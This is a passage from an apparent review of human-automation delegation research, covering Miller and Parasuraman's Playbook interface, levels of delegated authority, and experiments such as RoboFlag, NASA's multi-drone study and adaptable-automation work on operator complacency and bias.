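For the third row, designers could show more clearly what an aid leaves out. Of Zhang and colleagues' 32 pilots, 17 wanted to know what the aid's evaluations covered, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the aid worked. But a general explanation beforehand is evidently not enough, because the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover had all been told that the aid used only the information in the table. A note beside the recommendation saying that the aid did not account for traffic might have worked better,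 though the experiment did not test this.

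## How flexible delegation works

The pilots who realised that Hanover would fill up knew something their aid left out. They could have told a colleague to choose any airport except Hanover. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed that operators should be able to instruct machines in this way, with as much or as little detail as they want.

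Engineers have mostly applied the idea to military drones. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote that each drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. They were working on a US defence research programme that aimed to have one person control five or more drones. Nobody can steer five aircraft at once with a joystick, so the controller would have to work more like a team captain, who calls a play and relies on the players to carry it out.

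### A shared model of the task

A captain can call a play in a word or two because the players already know what it involves. The proposed substitute for that knowledge is a *shared task model*, a tree that divides large tasks into smaller ones, in terms that both the operator and the planning software can use. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of photographing a target from the air:

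- Overfly the target
  - Get an aircraft into the air
  - Fly to the target
    - Fly to a waypoint (repeated as needed)
  - Photograph the target
  - End the mission

The operator can delegate at any point in the tree. Calling "overfly" leaves the choice of aircraft and route to the software. An operator who cares about the route can instead specify the waypoints and still leave the photography to the software.

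The tree also records which tasks are compulsory, which are optional and which must come first. In Miller and colleagues' 2002 model, a ground attack must include flying in, attacking and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences, for which the model lists three methods. Take-off must come first. A trained pilot would know all this from the mission's name, but designers have to write it down for a machine.

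Designers also have to decide how far down the tree should go. Software needs detail that no operator wants to deal with, such as individual control settings, so the operator's part of the tree can stop sooner. Where it stops depends on the job. In one system the smallest available command might be "move to this position", while in another the operator could also set a speed. Operators can't take over at a finer level of detail than the designers have provided.

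### How much to hand over

According to Miller, an operator decides how much authority and what resources to delegate, as well as how large a task. An assistant who can book any trip within a $5,000 limit has more freedom than one who must ask about anything over $100, even if both must get the boss to Los Angeles by Monday.

Miller suggests seven levels of authority. Five closely match the modes in MITRE's scale, which range from a person acting alone to a machine acting with no human involvement. At one of the other two levels, the machine acts freely but must report what it does, and at the other it only comments on the operator's own plan.

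An operator could set a different level for each task. In Miller's example, the machine needs approval to get an aircraft into the air, has full authority over the flight to the target, only recommends how to take the photograph, and reports how it ended the mission. So one number can't describe how automated the mission is. Miller sees the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scheme as a coarse grouping of tasks like these.

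The drawback is that the operator has to remember which combination of levels is in force, and seven levels for each of four tasks allow 2,401 combinations. The Playbook systems that existed in 2005 mostly avoided this problem by keeping authority the same throughout. They produced a plan and submitted it for approval, either before or while carrying it out.

### Five ways to give an instruction

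Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways to delegate, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. An operator can combine them.

| What the operator gives | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Put this airfield out of use" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A full or partial plan | "Fly an airfield-denial mission" | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
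| Something to avoid | "Do not fly through this valley" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | "Meet at this point afterwards" | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | "Medical messages matter more than video" | Choose the options that score best |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when conditions are not ideal. If a bridge has collapsed, a ground robot given a goal can look for another way across, and may do something its operator did not expect. A robot given a plan that names the bridge should stop and report. Its behaviour is easier to predict, but the operator then has to solve the problem.

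Priorities are useful when a supervisor must give instructions long before knowing what will happen. Miller and colleagues developed a system of this kind for sharing out limited capacity on a battlefield communications network. A commander writes rules that attach a value to particular outcomes. The software then works out which rules each option would satisfy and compares the values. In the simplest version, which adds them up, the score of an option is

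*V* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where *w* is the value of a rule and *s* is 1 if the option satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that delivering medical messages is worth 10 points, live video 4 and routine reports 1. If the network can carry either the medical messages or both of the others, the scores are 10 and 5, and the medical messages go first.

This sum leaves out any consideration that nobody wrote a rule for. The flight planner that routed pilots between two thunderstorms had a similar gap, because its search did not account for the chance that the forecast was wrong.

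At the time of Miller's paper, no single system offered all five methods. The Playbook prototypes accepted plans and things to include. Miller expected that adding support for things to avoid would be fairly easy, and that adding support for goals would require some changes to the task model.

### A play from call to cancellation

A play contains a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several receivers run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The receivers can run in many patterns and it will still be a Hail Mary. If the quarterback runs with the ball instead, it is a different play, even if it gains as much ground.

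Miller and colleagues worked with Honeywell Laboratories to develop a prototype for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions. The prototype shows what happens when an operator uses a play.

1. **Call.** The operator picks one of three missions, such as "airfield denial", which means stopping an enemy from using an airfield.
2. **Choice of parameters.** The operator marks the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point on a map. The operator can also choose the aircraft and fill in smaller tasks, such as whether to fly in formation, or leave all this to the software.
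3. **Planning and feasibility check.** The planning software fills in whatever is missing. If it can't find a workable plan, for instance because the target is too far away for the available fuel, it reports this.
4. **Display.** The screen shows the plan as a set of tasks that the operator can still change. A timeline shows what each aircraft will be doing and when.
5. **Execution.** A separate program makes small adjustments as the mission unfolds and passes commands to the aircraft's control software.
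6. **Revision.** The operator changes part of the plan, and the software has to check the new version. It also has to take account of what has already happened, since an aircraft in flight does not need to take off again.
7. **Cancellation.** The operator ends the play, and the vehicles need something safe to do next, because an aircraft can't simply stop in mid-air.

The prototype was for use on the ground before a mission and covered the steps up to the finished plan. Changing plays in flight was still under development. Designers can use drones' existing emergency behaviour to handle cancellation. Miller mentions control systems that return a drone to a set point when it loses its control signal.

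With this prototype, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft in as few as five selections, one for the play and four for its locations. The software then fills in the rest of the plan, so the operator has to read it to know what the aircraft will do.

In a live demonstration at Fort Ord, California, on 23 April 2009, an operator used plays, with the help of voice commands, to control a real unmanned helicopter, a real ground robot and two simulated aircraft. The helicopter and the robot worked together to drop a load hanging beneath the helicopter. The demonstration was a proof of concept, so it can't show whether operators do better or worse with plays than with another kind of control.

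Plays should also make it easier to change a mission that is under way. Suppose a drop zone becomes unsafe while a helicopter is flying supplies there. The drop point is one parameter, so the operator can replace it without building a new mission, although the software must then recheck everything that depends on it, such as the route and the fuel. But if nobody finds out about the danger, the play may run as planned and deliver the load to the unsafe zone.

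### Competence, workload and unpredictability

Miller and Parasuraman base their argument for letting the operator choose on a trade-off between three things. *Competence* is the range of situations that the operator and machine can handle correctly between them. *Workload* is the effort this requires of the operator. *Unpredictability* is how hard it is for the operator to foresee what the machine will do.

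Handling more situations requires more decisions. Either the operator makes them, which raises workload, or the machine does, which leaves the operator with less to do but can make the outcome less predictable. Better technology or a better interface can ease this tradeoff, but for any given design, an increase in competence has to add workload or reduce predictability.

| Who sets the level of automation | Main advantage | Main cost |
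|---|---|---|
| Nobody (static automation) | The operator can learn what to expect | It can't adjust to new situations |
| The machine (adaptive automation) | It adjusts without effort from the operator | The operator may not expect the change |
| The operator (adaptable automation) | The operator knows which change to expect | The operator has to decide on it and make it |

Researchers have proposed adaptive and adaptable automation to remedy the problems of static automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists over-reliance, loss of skill and reduced situation awareness among those problems. It also mentions a criticism by Billings and Woods that such flexibility could make a system less predictable.

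That criticism applies most directly to adaptive automation. If a cockpit system takes over fuel monitoring whenever it detects that the pilot is busy, the pilot has to keep track of whether the system is currently doing the job. A pilot who hands over the job deliberately doesn't have this problem unless they forget having done so. There is also an argument from responsibility. In Miller's account of delegation, the supervisor is responsible for the result and should keep the authority that goes with that responsibility.

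Operators who choose how much to delegate still have to trade workload against unpredictability. Specifying every waypoint takes a good deal of work, but an operator who calls a whole mission in five selections has to accept much less predictable behavior. Flexible delegation lets operators make this choice separately for each task. For example, an operator could specify the route through a dangerous valley in detail and leave the flight home to the software.

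The weakness of flexible delegation is that operators have the least time to choose a level of automation when they are overloaded, which is also when they most need help. Adaptive automation can intervene without a request, so experiments are needed to compare how well the two approaches work.

### Why it might reduce complacency and bias

Miller and colleagues claimed in 2002 that delegation would improve situation awareness, decisions about when to use automation, overall performance, and even users' physical and mental health. They expected most of these benefits to come from keeping operators actively engaged in creating, reviewing and monitoring plans. But delegation could help in several ways, and it may be that only some of them work.

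One hypothesis is that *choosing and instructing keep the operator informed*. Someone who has picked the target, the route and the aircraft has had to think about each. Onnasch and colleagues suggested something similar when they compared choosing an action to producing a word rather than reading it. An experimenter could test this by having one person put together each plan, then giving it ready-made to a second person on the same display. If both knew equally little about the vehicles when the simulation stopped without warning, that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would also fail in practice if the first person's advantage faded within minutes, because a supervisor may have to watch a plan for hours.

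Another is that *stating an intention gives the operator correct expectations*. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller describes how an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues reviews their plans at the start. After that, the colleagues give occasional updates and interrupt only when something departs significantly from the plan. A machine could report in the same way. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save operators mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why, so what they have delegated should determine what they hear about. If stating an intention has this effect, people who have called a play should notice departures from it sooner than people who are watching the same vehicles without having called it.

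Even if reporting only departures from a plan works, it won't reveal a mistake in the plan itself. For example, an aircraft that follows a bad route exactly will report no departures. People who expect the play to succeed might also take longer than others to notice that it no longer suits the situation. An experiment would have to test for that separately.

Expectations can also be wrong because instructions are never complete. A football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents, because everyone shares that rule. Miller calls such unspoken rules and priorities the "backplane" of an instruction. Machines have only the parts that designers have built in, such as a warning when fuel gets low. Miller calls delegation "not a panacea" and accepts that combining the operator's instructions with what the machine fills in can produce unexpected results.

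Another hypothesis is that *using lower levels maintains operators' skills*. It would fail if records from real work showed that operators nearly always called whole plays, because they would then get little practice. It would also fail if operators who regularly gave detailed instructions lost their manual skill as fast as everyone else. That could easily happen, since placing waypoints on a map gives no practice in flying an aircraft by hand. Even steering with an autopilot's help did not fully prepare Blitch's students to land by hand.

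The last hypothesis is that *manual control stays within reach*. When static automation fails, the operator may have to take back the whole job. With a task tree, they could move down one level and correct a single waypoint while the machine continues with everything else. If this helps, operators should recover from a failure sooner with the intermediate levels than with only a switch between fully automatic and fully manual control. The hypothesis would be weakened if they took as long to recover, or if they kept calling plays that did not fit when a lower-level command would have solved the problem. Experimenters have tested this directly by putting operators in situations where no play fits.

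### What it costs

Calling a play is quick, but Miller acknowledges that more detailed instructions take more time and effort, and that reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer still. In return, the operator understands the plan better, and the result may be better too. A busy operator still has a good reason to skip the review or negotiation, even though it is the most informative way to delegate.

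Somebody also has to write the plays and test them. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these costs combine. Let *m* be the time it takes to do a job by hand, *c* the time to call and adjust a play, and *k* the time spent supervising it. If writing and testing the play takes *a*, then using it *n* times saves time overall only if

*n*(*m* − *c* − *k*) > *a*

Suppose a job takes ten minutes by hand, or one minute to call a play and six to supervise it. Each use saves three minutes, so a play that took 40 hours to write must be used 800 times to recover that time. If the operator stops supervising, each use saves nine minutes, and about 267 uses are enough. As long as nothing goes wrong, complacency makes plays look much more worthwhile. This calculation leaves out jobs that one person could not do by hand at all, such as steering several aircraft at once, where a play may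 be worth having even if it never saves any time.

Plays may also encourage the bias they are supposed to prevent. A play's plan looks complete, and the pilots in Layton's experiment who saw a complete route around the storms considered fewer alternatives than those who sketched their own. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo raise the same concern about aids that recommend decisions, because users may stop looking for other options. In the airfield-denial prototype, the menus listed only subtasks the software had judged feasible. This saves time, but an operator who trusts the menu won't see an option the software has wrongly ruled out. The feasibility check could also give false reassurance, because there can be enough fuel for a bad plan.

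Miller would presumably answer that the operator can always change a play or go down a level. But the operator must first notice that the play is wrong, and the system must have a command for what the operator wants to do. The prototype did not yet let users write new plays, although Miller thought they could eventually do so by adapting existing ones. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) later set the aim of matching all the flexibility that a human supervisor has. Until a system achieves that, operators depend on the people who write the plays, who can fail to foresee a situation just as the designers of any other aid can.

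### A 2026 framework for uncrewed boats

Designers still use these ideas, though not always in the way Miller and Parasuraman intended. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for naval teams working with uncrewed boats. The researchers, from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, took an eight-level scale from NASA and named the levels. Five of the names refer to delegation.

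| Level | Name | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Task delegation | Proposes tasks and carries out the one that the person selects |
| 5 | Play delegation | Selects a play within the person's goals and constraints, and allows time for a veto |
| 6 | Goal delegation | Works out its own tasks from a set of goals, and the person can step in only after it has started |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | Carries out a mission, informs the person only if necessary, and allows an override once it has started |
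| 8 | Mission delegation | Carries out a mission with no further contact |

At level 5 the machine chooses the play, whereas in Playbook the operator chooses it. If operators stay informed because they choose the play, "play delegation" at level 5 loses part of the benefit.

The researchers built interfaces for levels 4 and 6 and showed them to two naval experts, in a scenario that became more urgent in three steps. The experts did not clearly prefer either level. The researchers then designed a mixed version, in which the machine does most of the gathering and interpreting of information but leaves the person more say over decisions. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself and asks for approval before critical actions. Two other experts assessed this version, and they too preferred different levels for different stages of the work. The opinions of four people are useful to a designer,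 but they are little evidence of how crews would perform when the machine got something wrong.

van Tuijn and colleagues list two risks of their mixed design. People may lose track of who is in control, and they may rely too much on the machine's early interpretation and step in too late. There is another in the details of the approval step. In one version, a critical action goes ahead either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is looking at something else when the countdown ends has then approved the action without knowing it.

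## Experiments with plays that fit and plays that do not

A play is a useful shortcut only if its plan suits the situation. Researchers have tested whether calling a play works better than steering by hand when the play suits the job. There is much less evidence on how operators cope when no suitable play exists. All the experiments below used simulated robots or drones.

### Capture the flag

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) used RoboFlag, a game in which one person commands a team of robots and tries to capture the flag of an opponent who has the same number. Participants supervised up to eight robots through a simple version of Playbook. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, set waypoints by hand, or both.

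In one experiment, participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. They succeeded more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. This is encouraging, but designers can foresee both possibilities and write plays for each. An opponent who did something the designers hadn't foreseen would be a harder test.

A second experiment examined whether manual control was still useful. Participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported slightly more workload. This suggests that the plays did not cover everything worth doing in the game, since otherwise the waypoints should have added only work. The extra effort also fits Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off, in which handling more situations means more work for the operator or a less predictable machine.

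The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how much of the job a single command covered and in whether a command could go to several robots or only one. With four robots, participants performed better with the flexible interfaces than the restricted ones. With eight robots, this advantage disappeared.

That is an awkward result for flexible delegation, because one of the main reasons for developing it was to let one person control many vehicles. A likely explanation is that people with eight robots had no time to use the extra options. Suppose that each of *N* robots needs *r* corrections by hand every minute, and that each correction takes *t* seconds. The corrections then take up this share of the operator's time:

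*Nrt*/60

If each robot needs one ten-second correction a minute, four robots take up about 67% of the operator's time and eight take up 133%. An operator with eight robots could not keep up with the corrections, even with the manual commands still on the screen. These numbers are invented. Another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that the game became too hard for the choice of interface to matter.

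Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model that represented the operator's work as a network of tasks, and ran it many times with random variation. Its results closely matched how participants' workload changed between interfaces. Such a model could help designers estimate workload before building an interface, but matching workload doesn't show that it could predict what people do when a play goes wrong.

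*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), which Parasuraman co-wrote, proposed a delegation interface for the US Army. He and his colleagues cautioned that RoboFlag had only partially validated the idea, in a relatively simple task, and that designers had often thought an interface was beneficial because they had not tested it enough.

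Freedy and colleagues particularly wanted tests of two possible drawbacks: increased or unbalanced workload, and long switching times between tasks. Switching could be a problem for flexible delegation because an operator may supervise three robots through a play while steering a fourth by hand. Each time the operator switches, they have to recall what the robots are doing and which commands apply. Time spent on this reduces the benefit of having both kinds of control.

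### Two people sharing a pool of drones

The NASA study *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) tested plays in a more realistic task. Two people shared three or five simulated drones. One watched the entrance of a city building, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road. Either could ask the other to hand over a drone.

The participants were six pairs of friends or co-workers, all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had military, piloting or drone experience. They practised on four 12-minute missions before the experiment and on two more with each kind of control.

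The participants' most important task was to fire on armed military vehicles. A military vehicle could suddenly acquire a gun, so they had to follow each one until it acquired a gun or stopped. Before firing, they had to confirm the target with a second drone's camera. They also had to mark civilian vehicles as friendly and answer chat messages about the mission, such as how many drones they were controlling.

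Participants earned 50 points for firing on an armed vehicle and lost 100 for firing on anything else. If *p* is the chance that the target is right, firing brings an average of

50*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

points, which is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds. The scoring rules stayed in view throughout, so participants had a good reason to check before firing.

Each pair worked in three ways. With manual control, they set each drone's waypoints on a map and turned its camera with a hand controller. With *sensor tools*, they had the same controls plus three functions that showed which drones had a good view of a place, kept a camera covering the same area as the drone moved, and pointed several cameras at one spot.

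When plays were available, participants could call one to watch a place, patrol a road, or prepare to fire. They could choose the drones themselves or let the software choose. The play for preparing to fire locked the cameras on the target and put the laser and a missile on standby, but the participant still had to switch on the laser and fire.

| Result | Plays | Manual control | Sensor tools |
|---|---|---|---|
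| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 66% | 62% | 48% |
| Armed vehicles correctly fired on | 60% | 56% | 32% |
| Time taken to fire on a target in the city | 33 seconds | 65 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Chat messages answered | 55% | 64% | 54% |
| Time taken to answer a message | 24 seconds | 28 seconds | 32 seconds |

(In their discussion, Fern and colleagues give the firing accuracy with plays as 56%, but this is the figure for manual control in their results.)

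Participants' overall scores with plays and with manual control did not differ significantly, and both were significantly higher than their scores with the sensor tools. Plays had a clearer advantage over manual control in marking civilian vehicles and in the time taken to fire in the city.

But participants fired just as quickly with the sensor tools as with plays. Fern and colleagues think both saved time by helping people find the target with a second camera, which was hard to do by hand among tall buildings and other traffic. A button that points two cameras at the same place might therefore provide much of this benefit without a system of plays. On the road, where vehicles took longer to find but stayed in the area longer, the three kinds of control didn't differ significantly in time to fire.

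The firing times are also hard to interpret without the accuracy figures, because they presumably cover only the vehicles that participants managed to fire on, which was about a third of them with the sensor tools. If participants gave up on the harder targets or ran out of time, that could make their average look fast.

### What people missed while using plays

The nearest thing to a drawback of using plays in this study was that participants answered a smaller share of their chat messages, about 10 percentage points lower than with manual control. Each mission had only six messages, so this is less than one extra missed message per mission, but it is worth explaining because plays should have left people with more time to read them.

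Fern and colleagues suggest that manual control made people look around more of the screen, while plays and sensor tools drew their attention to the cameras. The screen layout makes this plausible. The camera pictures were on the right, and the chat window was at the bottom left, below the map on which participants set waypoints. Participants steering by hand had to keep looking back at the map and may have noticed new messages below it, while those using plays had less reason to look at that side of the screen.

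The study did not track eye movements, so this explanation remains untested. When people handed over the steering, they may also have lost a habit of looking that helped them with a different job, a side effect that an operator could easily overlook. Moving the chat window closer to the cameras would be a simple test.

The other results make it hard to say whether plays freed attention. With plays, participants marked more civilian vehicles and answered messages sooner when they did answer, which Fern and colleagues take as signs of spare capacity. But they also answered fewer messages, which suggests the opposite. Participants reported moderate workload, near the middle of the scale, with all three kinds of control.

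Earlier studies had been more favourable on workload. Fern and colleagues cite experiments by Fern and Shively (2009), Shaw and colleagues (2010), and Miller, Shaw and colleagues (2011) as showing that operators performed better and had less workload with Playbook than with manual control or with automation for one drone at a time. The comparison with single-drone automation suggests that part of the benefit may come from coordinating several drones with one command, rather than from automation in general.

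### Why an ill-suited aid can be worse than none

Participants did much worse with the sensor tools than with no aid, correctly firing on 32% of armed vehicles instead of 56%, even though the tools weren't faulty. Fern and colleagues think participants had trouble working out when to use each tool and may have spent time exploring the functions instead of doing the job. It is harder to see when to use a tool that keeps a camera's coverage constant than a play called "prosecute target", because the tool could help with many jobs or might not help with any.

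Participants' opinions of the tools were a poor guide to how well they performed with them. On average, they rated both the tools and the plays 6.75 for usefulness on a seven-point scale. In their discussion, Fern and colleagues add that later ratings were less favourable, and that many participants thought the tools had made it harder to fire on targets. A buyer who asked people only whether they liked an aid could easily choose one that made their work worse.

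More practice might have changed the result. One participant preferred plays for setting up surveillance and the camera-linking tool for firing on a target, so people were beginning to develop their own strategies. An experienced crew might combine plays and tools better than beginners who had two practice missions with each.

Participants also did better with more drones, scoring 62% on average with five and 55% with three. In the city, they marked 60% of civilian vehicles with five drones and 47% with three. In RoboFlag, by contrast, adding robots removed the advantage of flexible control, but the jobs were very different. With the drones, two people shared the work, and an extra drone gave them another camera without requiring constant steering. Designers therefore can't assume that the same number of vehicles per person suits every mission.

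Fern and colleagues concluded that plays had helped because they suited the assigned jobs. They warned that a small set of plays was unlikely to fit well where tasks change often, and that operators would then need an easy way to modify them. The warning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Each of the three plays matched one of the participants' main jobs, and no planned event made a play unsuitable. To test whether fit matters, researchers would have to give people the same plays for jobs the plays suit and for jobs they don't.

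### When no play fits

Miller, Shaw, Parasuraman and their colleagues use the term *non-optimal play environment* (NOPE) for a situation with no play, or only one that fits badly. They proposed a taxonomy of such situations and studied some of them in three experiments for the US Army.

The difference between having no play and having a poor one matters because the two situations give the operator different cues. The examples below use the plays from the NASA study, but none of these events happened in it.

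| Problem | Example | What the operator needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| No play exists for the job | A commander asks for a search of open country, away from any marked road | Plan the search by hand |
| A play covers only part of the job | The drones watch the front entrance while vehicles leave by the back | Notice the gap and send another drone |
| A play uses an unsuitable method | Trees hide the road from the route that the software has chosen | Change the route |
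| A play stops being suitable | The vehicles leave the road, but the drones continue to patrol it | Cancel the play or direct the drones elsewhere |

An operator with no play for an open-country search will soon notice, because the menu has none to call. In the other examples, the drones carry out the play correctly and the screen shows a normal mission. The difference resembles that between an aid that gives no advice and one that gives wrong advice. An operator may be slower with no play but make a worse mistake with one that fits poorly, although these experiments did not establish that.

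Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias would harm performance in such situations. Each could affect a different part of the operator's response.

Complacent operators would check a running play too seldom and so discover late that the vehicles had left the road. Expectation could also delay discovery, even for operators who did check. An operator who expects vehicles at the front entrance may take an empty picture to mean that there are none, when they are leaving by the back.

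Loss of training would matter after the operator had noticed that no play fits, because someone who nearly always calls plays gets less practice at setting waypoints and may be slow or clumsy when they have to do it. Automation bias could lead the operator to use the nearest available play even when the camera pictures show that it doesn't fit.

A useful experiment would try to separate these effects. The total time an operator takes to respond is

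*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃

where *t*₁ is the time needed to notice the problem, *t*₂ the time needed to decide what to do, and *t*₃ the time needed to do it. Complacency and expectation should mainly increase *t*₁. Automation bias could increase *t*₂ or lead to a wrong decision, and lack of practice should mainly increase *t*₃. To measure the parts, researchers would need to know when operators looked at the relevant picture and when they gave their first command, as well as when they finished.

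### A surprise that required manual control

Shaw and colleagues (2010) tested how operators responded when plays could not solve a problem. People supervised three drones at three levels of delegation, then faced one surprise event that required manual control. Those who had both high-level plays and manual control dealt with it fastest.

This is the opposite of what complacency would predict. If calling plays had made operators inattentive or out of practice, they should have been slower than operators who did more of the work by hand. The lumberjack effect also predicts that people will do worse after handing over more of the job. At least in this experiment, operators could use high-level plays and still step in quickly.

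The result also supports the hypothesis that delegation helps by keeping manual control readily available, but it doesn't establish the reason. Plays may have given operators more time to watch for trouble, so they noticed the event sooner. Or they may have noticed it no sooner than anyone else but had fewer other tasks to finish before responding. Their total response times would look the same either way.

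How easy the event was to notice also matters. An event that clearly demands action tests whether people can take over, but not whether they would realise that they should when a play has become unsuitable without obvious signs. The pilots who chose a risky route between two thunderstorms could have flown a different one but saw no reason to, so fast manual control would not have helped them.

Researchers can usually get a more precise result by measuring each person many times, but this doesn't work well in experiments on surprises, because an operator who has met one surprise will be looking out for the next. In the AutoCAMS experiments, one failure was enough to make people more careful. An experiment on a true first failure therefore gets only one useful response from each person.

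An invented example shows how much this limits a small experiment. Suppose that researchers compare two groups of *n* people whose response times have a standard deviation of *σ*. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

*σ*√(2/*n*)

With 12 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the standard error of the difference between two group means is about 4 seconds. The true difference would have to be about 12 seconds for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With 48 people in each group, it would have to be about 6 seconds. Experiments with a few dozen people can therefore detect large effects of plays on how people handle surprises, but could easily miss smaller effects that would matter in a real emergency.

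### Who is responsible for a bad play?

Miller suggests that when a delegated job goes badly, the supervisor can look for the cause by asking whether the subordinate received the instruction, understood it as the supervisor did, and could carry it out. With a badly fitting play, the answer to all three questions may be yes. The drones watched the entrance the operator chose, and the mistake was choosing only that entrance.

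Miller's account makes the supervisor responsible for such mistakes. A subordinate who notices that an instruction will have bad consequences can help by saying so, but has no duty to. This is a reasonable way to assign authority, but it leaves operators without help in the situations they find hardest to recognise.

Designers can help somewhat by having the software check each play against its built-in priorities before starting it. Miller compares this with oil refineries and nuclear plants, where controllers' commands operate within built-in fail-safe limits.

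When a plan fails, people can change it to serve the same goal. A quarterback who can't throw the planned pass may run with the ball instead, because he knows that the team wants to gain ground. A drone would need a similar understanding of the mission to send itself to the back entrance. If it checked only fuel and safety limits, it would not detect that the play was watching the wrong entrance. Giving the drone the freedom to change plays could save some that are failing, but would also make it harder for operators to predict.

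### How strong is the evidence?

Miller and Parasuraman both took part in the RoboFlag experiments and in the work by Shaw and colleagues. Miller works for Smart Information Flow Technologies, the company behind Playbook, and Parasuraman had helped to develop the idea of flexible delegation. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and designers have good reasons to test their own work. But designers may unintentionally favour their interface by choosing tasks that suit it or training participants to use it especially well.

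The NASA study comes closest to an independent test. Miller was not an author, and four of the seven authors had helped develop the sensor tools that produced the worst results. However, the study was not fully independent, because some of the other authors had published drone research with Miller. An independent replication would need researchers who had no part in developing plays to build their own tasks and choose the surprise events.

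The NASA study was also smaller than its number of results might suggest. Twelve people each flew 12 missions, giving up to 144 results for each measure. But the two people in a pair shared drones and could help or hinder each other, so their results weren't independent. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but apparently not between pairs, so it may have made some effects look more certain than they were.

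Keen video-game players were useful recruits because they could quickly learn to handle several cameras. Professional drone operators might benefit more from plays if they were slower with the hand controller, or less if they had years of practice in manual control. They might also be better at recognising when a play doesn't suit a mission, since that depends on knowledge of the job that a few practice missions can't provide.

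The short missions are a bigger problem for studying complacency. Each pair used plays in only four eight-minute missions, or 32 minutes in total, with a workload questionnaire after each. In the 1993 experiment with engine gauges, poor monitoring appeared after about 20 minutes. The NASA missions were also very busy, with 30 civilian vehicles, six to eight military ones and six chat messages in eight minutes. Someone watching a quiet road for hours would have far more opportunity to stop checking.

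In 2007, Freedy and colleagues described plans for a more demanding experiment. One person would supervise two ground robots and a helicopter as they searched a town for a car containing a bomb and made it safe for a convoy. The researchers planned to block the road, cut communications and make vehicles break down to make the operator revise the mission.

Those events would test recovery from problems that are fairly easy to see. To test complacency and bias as well, researchers could add a problem that triggers no alarm, such as a second bomb outside the area the operator told the robots to search. They could then compare operators who called the search as a play with operators who set each waypoint, and record who looked beyond the search area before sending the convoy through.

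## Letting the operator choose the level of automation

The plays in the Playbook experiments mostly suited the jobs, so the participants seldom had to decide how much help they needed. A simpler kind of adaptable automation leaves that decision to the operator, who picks from a short list of levels, such as "advise me", "act if I agree" or "act unless I object", and can change the level at any time. This helps only if operators choose suitable levels and change them when the job changes.

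### Which levels people choose

Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz, David Wastell and their colleagues have studied these choices in simulated process control, including AutoCAMS, the spacecraft life-support simulation. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five of their experiments, in which 154 people could choose from up to six levels. About 95% of them used one level more than half the time, usually one in the middle of the range. Most people seldom switched, and when they did, they usually moved only a little way up or down.

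One of the group's experiments tested how people cope when the automation's reliability changes. Forty people trained for three hours with automation that was either fully or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either fully or 60% reliable. Most chose a level at which the automation did most tasks but left the decisions to them. With unreliable automation they performed worse and felt less confident. With fully reliable automation they became complacent, although they could have taken back more of the work at any time.

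Training with the unreliable system made little difference to any of this, which is surprising because missed alarms in training had helped Bahner's students notice the first missed alarm in their test. Two and a half hours with a new level of reliability may have replaced what people learned in training. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since each combination of training and test had only about ten people.

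*Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and colleagues, 2011) examined whether people choose different levels of automation under stress. Sixty people trained on AutoCAMS for four hours, then worked for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. One group could change levels freely, another was prompted to choose, and a third had to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harm done by the noise, partly because people chose higher levels when it was noisy. Forced choice was marginally better than the other two. But every group could influence the level, so the experiment can't show whether a well-chosen fixed level would have worked as well.

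People evidently change the level of automation when their working conditions get worse. Their usual reluctance to switch may only be because they have found a level that suits a steady job. It may also be habit, in which case they would keep the same level after it stopped being suitable. Researchers could test these two explanations by changing the job halfway through, so that a different level became best, and measuring how long people took to switch to it.

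### Whether people choose well

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, found that people did better when the researchers assigned them a level of automation than when they chose their own. Students had to tell short lines and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. In the first experiment, 36 students could choose among four levels. At the lowest they worked alone, and at the highest the machine's answer stood unless they vetoed it within three seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned students to a low or a high level.

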